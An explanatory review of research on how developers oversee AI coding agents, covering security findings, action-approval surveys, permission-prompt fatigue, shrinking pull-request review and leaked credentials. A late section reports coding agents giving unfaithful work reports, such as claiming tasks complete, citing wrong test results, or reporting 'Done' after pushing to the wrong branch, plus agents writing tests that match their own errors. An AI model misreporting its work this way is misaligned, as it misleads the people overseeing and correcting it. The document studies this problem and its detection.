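The type of task could explain part of the difference in security findings between vibe-coded and human-only commits. Two Semgrep rules produced 46 percent of the findings, and one of them alone produced 33 percent. That rule applies to GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs such as automated tests. It flags project settings that refer to someone else's component by a version tag, because the component's owner can later attach that tag to different code. The risk is real, but it arises whenever someone sets up automated jobs in the usual way, and developers may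 delegate that kind of setup to agents especially often. In the first version of SWE-chat, vibe-coded commits also removed far more findings than human-only ones (0.52 against 0.04 per 1,000 lines), which suggests that they touched more security-related code. The net increase was still 0.24 findings per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits, against 0.04 for human-only ones.

Skill could also matter. Someone who can't write a program without an agent has to vibe code, and may not recognise an unsafe command, whether they or the agent wrote it. Comparing vibe-coded and hand-written commits by the same developer on similar tasks would remove much of this difference in skill.

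Some Semgrep findings are false alarms, because a risky pattern is harmless if no attacker can reach it. False alarms distort the ratio only if they are more common in one mode than in another. In an invented example, equal amounts of code produce 38 findings in vibe coding and 10 in human-only work. If half of each are real, the numbers become 19 and 5, and the ratio stays at 3.8. If only a fifth of the vibe coding findings are real, but still half of the human-only ones, the numbers become 7.6 and 5, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Semgrep also misses faults that match none of its patterns, such as a page that lets customers open one another's invoices, so the true difference could also be larger.

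The remaining explanation is that users review vibe-coded changes less closely. The similar pushback rates across coding modes don't rule this out, because users who judge a program by its behaviour can complain often and still miss unsafe commands. Testing the explanation directly would require knowing which changes the developers had read, which the session logs don't record.

### Developers and sessions outside the dataset

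SWE-chat includes only developers who adopted a new logging tool, worked in public repositories and agreed to publish their sessions. Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. These developers may also care more than most about tracking what agents do, since the tool is made for that, and some may write more carefully because anyone can read their sessions. The dataset contains no proprietary company code, where agents might do worse with old, undocumented systems or better with well-organised internal libraries.

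Entire also misses many failures because it creates a checkpoint only when someone commits code. A developer who gives up on an agent and discards everything usually leaves no record. If the dataset included those sessions, the share of agent-written code that reached commits would be lower than 59.4 percent. For example, if agents wrote another 20 lines in abandoned sessions for every 100 that SWE-chat recorded, the share would be 59.4 / 120, or 49.5 percent.

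Anthropic has analysed a larger collection of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, roughly 400 times as many users as in SWE-chat. Those conversations are private, whereas other researchers can open a SWE-chat session, read what the user objected to, and check whether the label fits.

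## What 203 developers say they review and what they approve without close review

Session logs don't record which changes a developer read before committing them, but developers can report this in a survey. They can also report on action approval, the user's consent to a step that an agent proposes, such as running a command, opening a file or installing a package. The effects of such a step may never appear in the code. Suppose an agent repairing `import.py` asks to send the latest bank file to an online service that recognises date formats. If the developer agrees, the diff may show a correct repair, but the customers' payment details will have left the firm.

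In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about both code review and action approval, which let them test whether people who review code carefully also look closely at the actions they approve.

### From 583 submissions to 203 responses

The researchers recruited people over five weeks in August and September 2026. They began with social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and later added Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. A valid response earned six dollars. They kept about a third of the submissions:

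| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed attention checks, self-declared bots and similar | 122 | 461 |
| Completed too quickly | 251 | 210 |
| Rejected after manual review | 7 | 203 |

The time limit removed by far the most responses. In the pilot, the survey took a median of 24 minutes. Completion times among the remaining responses from social media and referrals fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. A statistical model estimated that a response taking 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either cluster, so the researchers dropped all responses under 13 minutes. That removed two thirds of the responses from this channel that had passed the earlier checks, and none from Prolific. The limit may have excluded some honest people who answered quickly, and a slow bot could have passed it. One of the seven responses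 the researchers rejected by hand included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The main results pointed in the same direction in both channels, which makes it less likely that the time limit produced them.

Of those who gave a country, 64 percent lived in the United States. Half used agents daily, 79 percent used Claude Code, and the median respondent had used agents for a year. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers don't claim they represent developers in general.

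The answers also describe what people believe they do. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month and kept the survey anonymous, which should help people remember and answer honestly. But respondents may disagree about whether a ten-second look counts as "close review", and they can misjudge their own habits. In Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, most participants said they reviewed all the code in the same way, although the group as a whole looked at AI-labelled passages for longer. The survey can show which habits people report together, but not how many errors they catch.

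### How they check the code

Respondents chose the methods they used to review agents' code from a list:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Comparing the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspecting diffs | 56% |
| Understanding the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Relying on automated tests or similar automatic checks | 38% |
| Asking another developer | 21% |
| Using another AI tool | 12% |

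Respondents mentioned some of these methods much less often in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of researchers who program. Only 2.8 percent mentioned a test suite, and 2 percent mentioned a review by a colleague. Scientists do test less formally than professional developers, but the format of the questions also affects the results. Wu and colleagues showed people a list, which reminded them of each method. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to describe one task and counted only the methods they wrote down, and about half of the accounts named a single method. The 38 percent and the 2.8 percent are therefore not comparable.

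The researchers also described some checks that could catch a silent fault. For example, 7.5 percent compared the output with a result they already had, and 8.9 percent consulted documentation or another reference. Six of the 506 people worked through the mathematics by hand. The invoice program ran without errors despite its fault, but comparing this month's number of reminders with last month's would have exposed it.

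Hardly anyone in Wu and colleagues' survey found reviewing easy. Of the respondents, 55 percent had difficulty with large changes across several files, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Sixty-nine percent said that reading line by line could not keep up with agents' output, a problem that depends partly on how much code a team can review.

Only 20 percent of respondents logged or audited agents' actions. More set controls beforehand, with 63 percent requiring approval or a warning before risky actions and 53 percent restricting what the agent could access. A developer who relies on approval and keeps no log may be able to notice a bad command only when the approval prompt appears.

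### Careful review of code and quick approval of actions

Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools, and 64 percent often did so for at least one type.

Developers who often approve one type without close review tend to do the same with others. If these habits were independent, and even if only 21 percent of developers often approved each type this way, 81 percent (1 − 0.79⁷) would do so for at least one of the seven types. The actual share was lower, so some developers must often approve several types without close review while others do so for none.

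The main comparison concerns people who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents generated. The table also compares people by their awareness of security and privacy incidents.

| Group | Often approved some type without close review | Did not | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 64 | 41 | 61% |
| Reviewed less of it carefully | 65 | 32 | 67% |
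| Knew of an incident or worrying practice | 103 | 44 | 70% |
| Knew of none | 20 | 26 | 43% |

Wu and colleagues express the first difference as an odds ratio. The odds for a group are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so

odds ratio = (64 / 41) / (65 / 32) = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that careful code reviewers were as likely as the others to approve actions without close review. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.41 to 1.42, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. They are also compatible with careful reviewers being a good deal more cautious about actions than the others, or slightly less cautious. If the true share among the other developers is 67 percent, the interval corresponds to a share of 45 to 74 percent among the careful reviewers.

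The survey therefore can't establish that careful code review makes no difference to action approval. It does support the claim that many developers who say they review code carefully also often approve some actions without looking closely. Even this depends on a broad criterion, which counts a developer who reads every command but lets the agent fetch web pages freely among the 61 percent. Wu and colleagues treat quick approval as a habit, not a mistake, since it can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action.

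One particular review method did go with more caution. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to give quick approval for four types of action: reading sensitive files, using personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. The researchers measured this with a rank-biserial correlation, which considers every possible pair of one developer who inspects diffs and one who does not:

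*r* = (share of pairs in which the diff inspector gives quick approval more often) − (share in which the other developer does)

For these four types, *r* was between −0.33 and −0.25, which means that the developer who did not inspect diffs was quicker to approve in more of the pairs, by 25 to 33 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. People who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general. This was one of several tentative findings from a search through 76 combinations of review method and action type, only six of which were statistically significant.

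Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report closer checks elsewhere to make up for it. In 48 of 77 combinations of work activity and action type, more autonomy was associated with more frequent quick approval. Autonomy was not significantly associated with the use of any safeguard.

Wu and colleagues' survey also left out standing permissions, which let an agent take certain steps without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allowed some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Two developers could give the same survey answer even if one saw a prompt for every command and the other saw prompts only for a few unusual ones.

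### Awareness of incidents

Developers who knew about a security or privacy incident involving agents, or about a worrying practice such as passwords written into generated code, were more likely to approve actions without close review (odds ratio 3.02, interval 1.46 to 6.38). The interval is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

People who use agents heavily have more opportunities to hear about incidents and more prompts to approve, so the ratio does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76. But the survey did not count prompts, and two daily users can face very different numbers of them.

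Quick approvals could also have led to some of the problems that these developers knew about. Or people who know more about security may be more willing to admit that they skip checks. The developers answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first. A researcher could find out by giving half of a group of developers a report of a real incident and comparing what the two halves approve.

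The association is still a reason to doubt that general warnings are enough. Respondents' concern about risks was not linked to their use of any safeguard either. Bappy and colleagues also found that knowing about a risk did not lead developers to mention it in their first prompts.

### Approving each step or watching the whole

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined people's behavior rather than their recollections. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than newer users, but they also used full auto-approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

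Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method, from approving steps to watching and stepping in, although automatic approval alone might look like complacency. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Other evidence shows that people focus on directing the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight as a set of practices that runs from configuring the agent and planning the task to verification. In the roughly 400,000 sessions analysed for Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about 10 actions on average. Approving every action could therefore mean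 about 40 decisions per session, though agents differ in which actions need approval.

But a higher rate of interruptions is weak evidence of closer attention. Anthropic points out that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can object before anything happens. Someone who turns on automatic approval may have to interrupt more often to keep the same control. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the trend may just be people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

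People who watch an agent's overall work may also be looking for the wrong kind of problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. An agent that has misunderstood a task often works on it for minutes, which gives the user time to notice, but a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reads it. Such actions seem to be rare. In a sample that was not limited to programming, Claude judged only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on Anthropic's public interface to be irreversible.

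Approving each step does not guarantee attention either. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement of its automatic mode. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they review plans more closely than commands, but they can also reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable measures of attention.

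The announcement also reports an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

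Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an independent experiment, gave a less bleak result. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions beyond what it should have done. People who reviewed every action approved 40 percent of these, while people who had first written their own rules approved 67 percent of those that still reached them as prompts.

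The two experiments used different tasks and actions, so no single factor explains the gap between 40 percent and the 86 percent of testers who accepted a dangerous command. People may have been more alert when they faced seven bad actions in one simulated day than when they faced one among dozens of routine prompts. Both experiments show that people can read a prompt, be free to refuse, and still approve something harmful.

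For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and set stricter limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked also depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the work. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent should not treat it as a lasting preference.

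The evidence partly supports both interpretations. Many users have moved their attention from single steps to the overall direction, and they often check single steps poorly. If people refuse so few dangerous commands, giving up manual approval may reduce protection less than it seems to. But none of these studies measured how often someone watching an agent stops a harmful action in time. Researchers could plant the same dangerous command in sessions with and without approval prompts, and count how many people stop it before it takes effect.

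### How distrust and unchecked code coexist

Developers can also say they distrust AI-generated code and still commit some of it unchecked. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on answers from 1,149 people in October 2025, found that 96 percent do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always check it before committing. At least 48 percent of respondents therefore neither fully trusted the code nor fully agreed that they always checked it, since only 4 percent fully trusted it.

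Both figures depend on a strict cut-off. The 96 percent includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that AI code is functionally correct, and few programmers would completely agree that a colleague's code is either. The 48 percent includes only people who completely agreed that they always check. Another 27 percent appear to have agreed somewhat, and they could include people who check nearly everything but occasionally let a one-line change through.

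Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code automatically, and promotes it in a chapter of the report as essential for AI-generated code. In its summary, Sonar also says that SonarQube users are 44 percent less likely to have outages caused by such code. The company therefore benefits if readers think developers need help with checking. This doesn't make the survey answers false, but it is a reason to look at the wording behind the headlines.

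As the cost-benefit formula implies, developers who distrust AI output can still sensibly leave some code unchecked when a failure would do little harm. Several of the developers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed reviewed production code more strictly than internal or experimental code. Among Sonar's respondents, 88 percent said their team or company used AI for prototypes and experiments. A developer who checks everything except throwaway scripts can't truthfully answer "always". Sonar also asked only about checks before a commit, and the code may still go through tests or a colleague's review afterwards.

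Low stakes can't fully explain why developers approve actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 people worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they approved without close review more often than the other respondents. They may have had other protections, such as isolated test environments, but nothing in the survey suggests that they looked more closely at the prompts.

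Time is another reason. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other work were somewhat more likely to report doing this. Forty-six percent of respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

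Distrusting AI-generated code in general is also easier than finding the fault in a particular piece. In Sonar's survey, 61 percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Knowing this gives reviewers a reason to check but doesn't help them decide where to look. Among the researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues, more experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves than in the tool, while less experienced ones had more confidence in the tool. Both groups nevertheless reported much the same methods of checking.

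Distrust does seem to lead to a good deal of work. In Sonar's survey, 59 percent said they put moderate or substantial effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 38 percent said that AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's, while 27 percent said it took less. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Most said they spent less time writing code with an assistant, and the balance of their work shifted modestly towards checking. These are perceptions from a period when agents were only starting to reach most developers. They suggest that people can check more than they used to and still leave some code unchecked, because the assistant produces more of it.

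Surveys with fixed answers are a poor way to find out which of these reasons applies to a given person. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 software professionals about their checks, asking "why" repeatedly until they reach the goal or value behind each one. One of their questions is what people do when careful evaluation conflicts with demands to produce more. They published the plan in July 2026, before starting the interviews.

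## Reviewing more code than people can read: pull requests and agents' own reports

Many teams review each pull request before merging it, so a colleague may read a change closely even if its author only skimmed it. This safeguard works only if colleagues have time to read. When agents multiply the number of pull requests, reviewers have to read faster, skip some, or rely on substitutes such as automated review and the agent's own report on its work.

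### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limits on AI use, and by the end of that period it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

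The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use raised the number to 1.46 times its earlier level. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

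The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which human reviewers wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

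| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The numbers are approximate because the published shares are rounded and may not cover exactly the same months as the figure for growth in volume. Reviewers as a group appear to have commented on more pull requests, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments per reviewer roughly doubled.

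A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also didn't give AI-authored code lighter treatment. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-authored ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. This fits Khojah and colleagues' finding that reviewers looked longer at code with an AI label.

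Pull requests with written human comments also took longer to merge. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This rose to 114 hours at the peak and was 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests improved in 2026 because more of them skipped written human review.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly. Over both one and two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

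An error leads to a revert only if reviewers miss it, someone notices it later, and that person undoes the change instead of repairing it. With *p* for the chance of an error and *d* for the chance that review finds it, as in the earlier formula, the share of pull requests that people revert because of errors is roughly

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *n* × *u*

where *n* is the chance that someone notices the error in time to be counted and *u* is the chance that they respond with a revert.

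Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of pull requests contain an error and reviewers catch 60 percent of these errors, so four per 100 pull requests get through. Better models then reduce the error rate to 5 percent, but hurried reviewers catch only 20 percent of them. Four errors per 100 pull requests still get through, and the revert rate stays the same, although reviewers now catch one error per 100 instead of six.

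Some errors also take a long time to notice. Nobody at the invoice firm would revert the change to `reminders.py` until someone wondered why customers had stopped receiving reminders. Even then, a developer might write a fix instead of reverting it, especially if later work depended on the change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data can't show whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones.

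In the study, pull requests with the company's AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This describes who or what writes reverts, so it doesn't show that people reverted AI-authored code less often. The merge rate, which drifted down from 91 to 85 percent, is also a poor measure of quality, because a merge is weaker evidence of quality once reviewers become more lenient or an automated system gives the approval.

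Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted how often developers undid agents' work in a set of 37,623 pull requests from public repositories. Developers reverted 6.1 percent of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5 percent of those by Devin, another coding agent, and 11.5 percent of those by a matched human group. Some of this variation could come from the kinds of tasks people gave each agent. The data end in July 2025, so the rates describe older versions of these products.

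### Merged without changes

People sometimes judge agents by how often developers merge their code unchanged. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents. Core developers, the regular contributors at the centre of a project, changed 28.3 percent of the 1,060 they accepted, while peripheral developers changed 23.5 percent of their 5,759. Overall, about three quarters were merged unchanged.

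*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) gives a lower figure. Of the merged pull requests written with Claude Code, 54.9 percent had a single commit, and the share for human-written ones was similar. This measure counts any further commit as a revision, even one the agent made at a reviewer's request, which may explain much of why the figure is lower.

Neither figure covers the pull requests that developers turned down. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), developers merged 71.5 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The unmerged ones tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks. If three quarters of the merged ones went in unmodified, developers accepted about 54 percent of all the submissions unchanged. The merge rate depends on the sample. It was 83.8 percent in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, but 61 percent among the 11,048 pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull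 Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covered only repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

An invented example shows how little the share of unmodified merges says about review. Of 100 pull requests, 55 are good, 20 need changes and 25 are useless:

- One team repairs the 20 and rejects the 25. It merges 75, of which 73 percent are unmodified.
- A stricter team rejects everything that isn't ready. It merges 55, all unmodified.
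- A careless team merges all 100 unread, so all of its merges are unmodified too.

The strictest and the most careless team get the same perfect score. Adding the merge rate would separate them here, but a pull request can fail without anyone judging its code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier research on abandoned pull requests, which found that contributors most often blamed a lack of response from the maintainers.

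The higher rate of changes by core developers is also ambiguous. They may see problems that others miss, or they may give agents harder tasks. Much of their work was reorganising the code and improving its documentation, so a modified pull request did not necessarily contain an error.

Analysing the code after a merge measures its quality more directly. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran Sonar's code checker, SonarQube, on Python projects before and after developers merged 1,210 bug fixes written by agents. *Merged, Not Measured* summarises the result as showing that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the resulting code.

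### How often a person reviews an agent's pull request

Estimates of how often people review pull requests written with AI vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of 9,616 agent-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of human-written ones in the same repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor.

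These estimates come from different projects and use different definitions of review, so they don't necessarily conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Agarwal, with the study of the company with the doubling target, shows how much one definition can matter. In public projects, 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, and the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

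The same study found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the usual level for human code. He and colleagues' company saw the opposite trend, possibly because it had a target for output and was building automated review into its process. Agarwal and colleagues also contrast their result with that of Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

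The number of comments can also be misleading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 25.9 percent of human review comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones. More comments could therefore mean that people were giving agents more instructions without examining the code more closely.

Some projects merge agents' pull requests without review as a matter of policy. *LGTM Characteristics of Auto Merged LLM based Agentic PRs* (2026) found that repositories tended to skip review for all agent-written pull requests or for none, and that more mature projects favoured none. The pull requests merged without review were smaller and more focused. Skipping review may be reasonable for some of these, but even a small change can contain a password.

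### Leaked credentials in agents' pull requests

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) counted how many such leaks got through review. They used a language model and manual analysis to check 4,022 agent-written pull requests for security smells, which are patterns in code or settings that often signal a weakness. They found at least one smell in 38.9 percent of them.

Of these smells, 82.3 percent concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside components and services a project relies on. As in SWE-chat, such findings can point to a real risk without showing that an attacker could break in today.

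Credentials written directly into the code, such as passwords and access keys, made up 99.6 percent of the smells rated critical. Human and automated review together missed 81.1 percent of the genuine leaked credentials before the code was merged. This is a rare estimate of error detection in ordinary work, because the researchers counted the errors themselves instead of relying on complaints. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, since a reviewer who spotted a password and had it erased from the project's history might leave no trace to count.

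People, not agents, had introduced 67.6 percent of the leaked credentials, so a reviewer who checks only the agent's lines would miss most of them. Kraishan similarly found that agents' code was less likely than human code to contain a security smell (odds ratio 0.63), partly because it had fewer hard-coded credentials.

Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may have become less vigilant. That is possible, but developers leaked passwords long before they had agents, and testing the idea would require measuring the same detection rate for comparable pull requests made without an agent.

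### When the agent's own report is wrong

A developer who can't read all the code may rely on the agent's summary of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions and results. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent intended to deceive or whether it succeeded at the task.

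To find clear examples, they searched SWE-chat for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. They classified 339 such claims:

| What the agent got wrong | Share of claims | Particular kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How much it had achieved | 69.3% | Claiming completeness with a part missing (32.4%); promising behaviour under conditions the code didn't handle (20.9%); treating an intermediate step as proof that a feature worked (16.5%) |
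| What it had done or observed | 13.3% | Wrong check results (6.2%), actions (3.8%) or quantities (3.2%) |
| The technical explanation | 12.4% | Unproven causes (7.4%) or incorrect rules about how software behaves (5.0%) |
| Which thing the evidence concerned | 8.3% | Wrong object (3.8%), version (3.5%) or source (0.9%) |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims fell into several categories. They cover only errors that users noticed. Exaggerated success is easy to notice because it becomes obvious as soon as someone tries the feature, so it may be less dominant among unfaithful claims in general.

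In one session, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request that conflicted with the main code. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests had passed, so checking them would only have made the report look more reliable. The user noticed the mistake by opening the pull request, which took seconds and showed that the conflicts were still there.

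Resolving a wrong claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under 6 minutes.

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 other reports and compared their claims with the logs of the preceding work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2 percent) and three or more in 57. They did not count a claim as unfaithful if the logs could not settle it. They caution that these figures describe their sample and not all agents' reports, partly because they selected one report per session regardless of how many it contained.

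They then tested whether an AI model could find these claims. Their detector gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the report and the log, and guides it through checks based on the four categories in the table. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The published scores imply the following approximate numbers for 2,356 claims, about 480 of them unfaithful:

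| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Unfaithful claims missed | Accurate claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided detector | 420 | 60 | 40 |
| Simple request | 290 | 190 | 80 |

In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the page had a "Load more" button instead. The guided detector caught this, but the model missed it when given the simple request. The detector could also be too strict. It flagged a true statement that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked at the file afterwards.

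Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share some errors, which would make the detector look better than it is. The detector also needs a log of the work, so a developer who receives a pull request with only a summary can't use the detector to check whether the tests ran.

### AI review of AI-written code

LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-seven percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…*).

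CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't keep up, and 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It may also benefit if readers worry about agents reviewing their own work, since it sells an outside reviewer.

In the same survey, 82 percent said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47 percent doesn't mean that people have stopped reviewing. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent must have given both answers. But manual review was often partial. While 58 percent said reviewers understood the intent of the code but not every detail, 11 percent said reviewers mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

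One argument for automated review is that many pull requests at He and colleagues' company would otherwise have received a silent approval or no review at all. An AI reviewer can examine every line of every pull request, however many there are. The experiment with unfaithful reports also shows that a model can find far more errors when it has the full log and specific questions. However, He and colleagues did not measure how many errors the company's AI reviewers found, so the 84 percent coverage is not evidence of how well they detected errors.

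The main worry is that the writer and the checker may make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that some code contains 100 errors and that each of two checks finds 60 percent of the errors it examines. If their misses are unrelated, the first check leaves 40 errors and the second leaves 16. But if half of those 40 come from a misunderstanding that affects both checks, the second check can find only 12 of the other 20, and 28 errors remain. The second check still helps, but it catches half as many errors as it would if the misses were unrelated.

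Tests can have the same problem. If an agent at the invoice firm mistakenly writes code to skip invoices without a due date, it may also write a test that requires them to be skipped. The code then passes, and if the same agent reviews it, it will probably approve it. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner found that the share of agents' pull requests that included tests rose from 31 to 52 percent over time, but they did not assess the quality of the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) identified error handling as a weakness in agents' testing, and error-handling code is what runs when, for example, a date is missing.

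Using a different model as the reviewer may help, since it won't share all the habits of the model that wrote the code, but it will share a misunderstanding that comes from the context. If a task description says that undated invoices are unimportant, any model that reads it may accept the same wrong fix. The detector for unfaithful reports doesn't show how well agents check themselves, because it used an OpenAI model, while most SWE-chat sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code.

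Human reviewers can also repeat an agent's mistake if they read its report first. In the LeadDev survey, 74 percent of respondents said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. This checking removes false alarms but can't reveal errors the tool missed. To find those, someone has to start from other evidence, such as the requirements, a test written before the code, or the number of reminders customers actually received.

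People don't have time to do this for every change. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests don't need human review. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, would send changes to payments, access rights and databases to an engineer responsible for that area, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Under this rule, a person would probably have checked the invoice program. But 68 percent of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer review, and only 22 percent said that their organisations tracked the defects that reached production.
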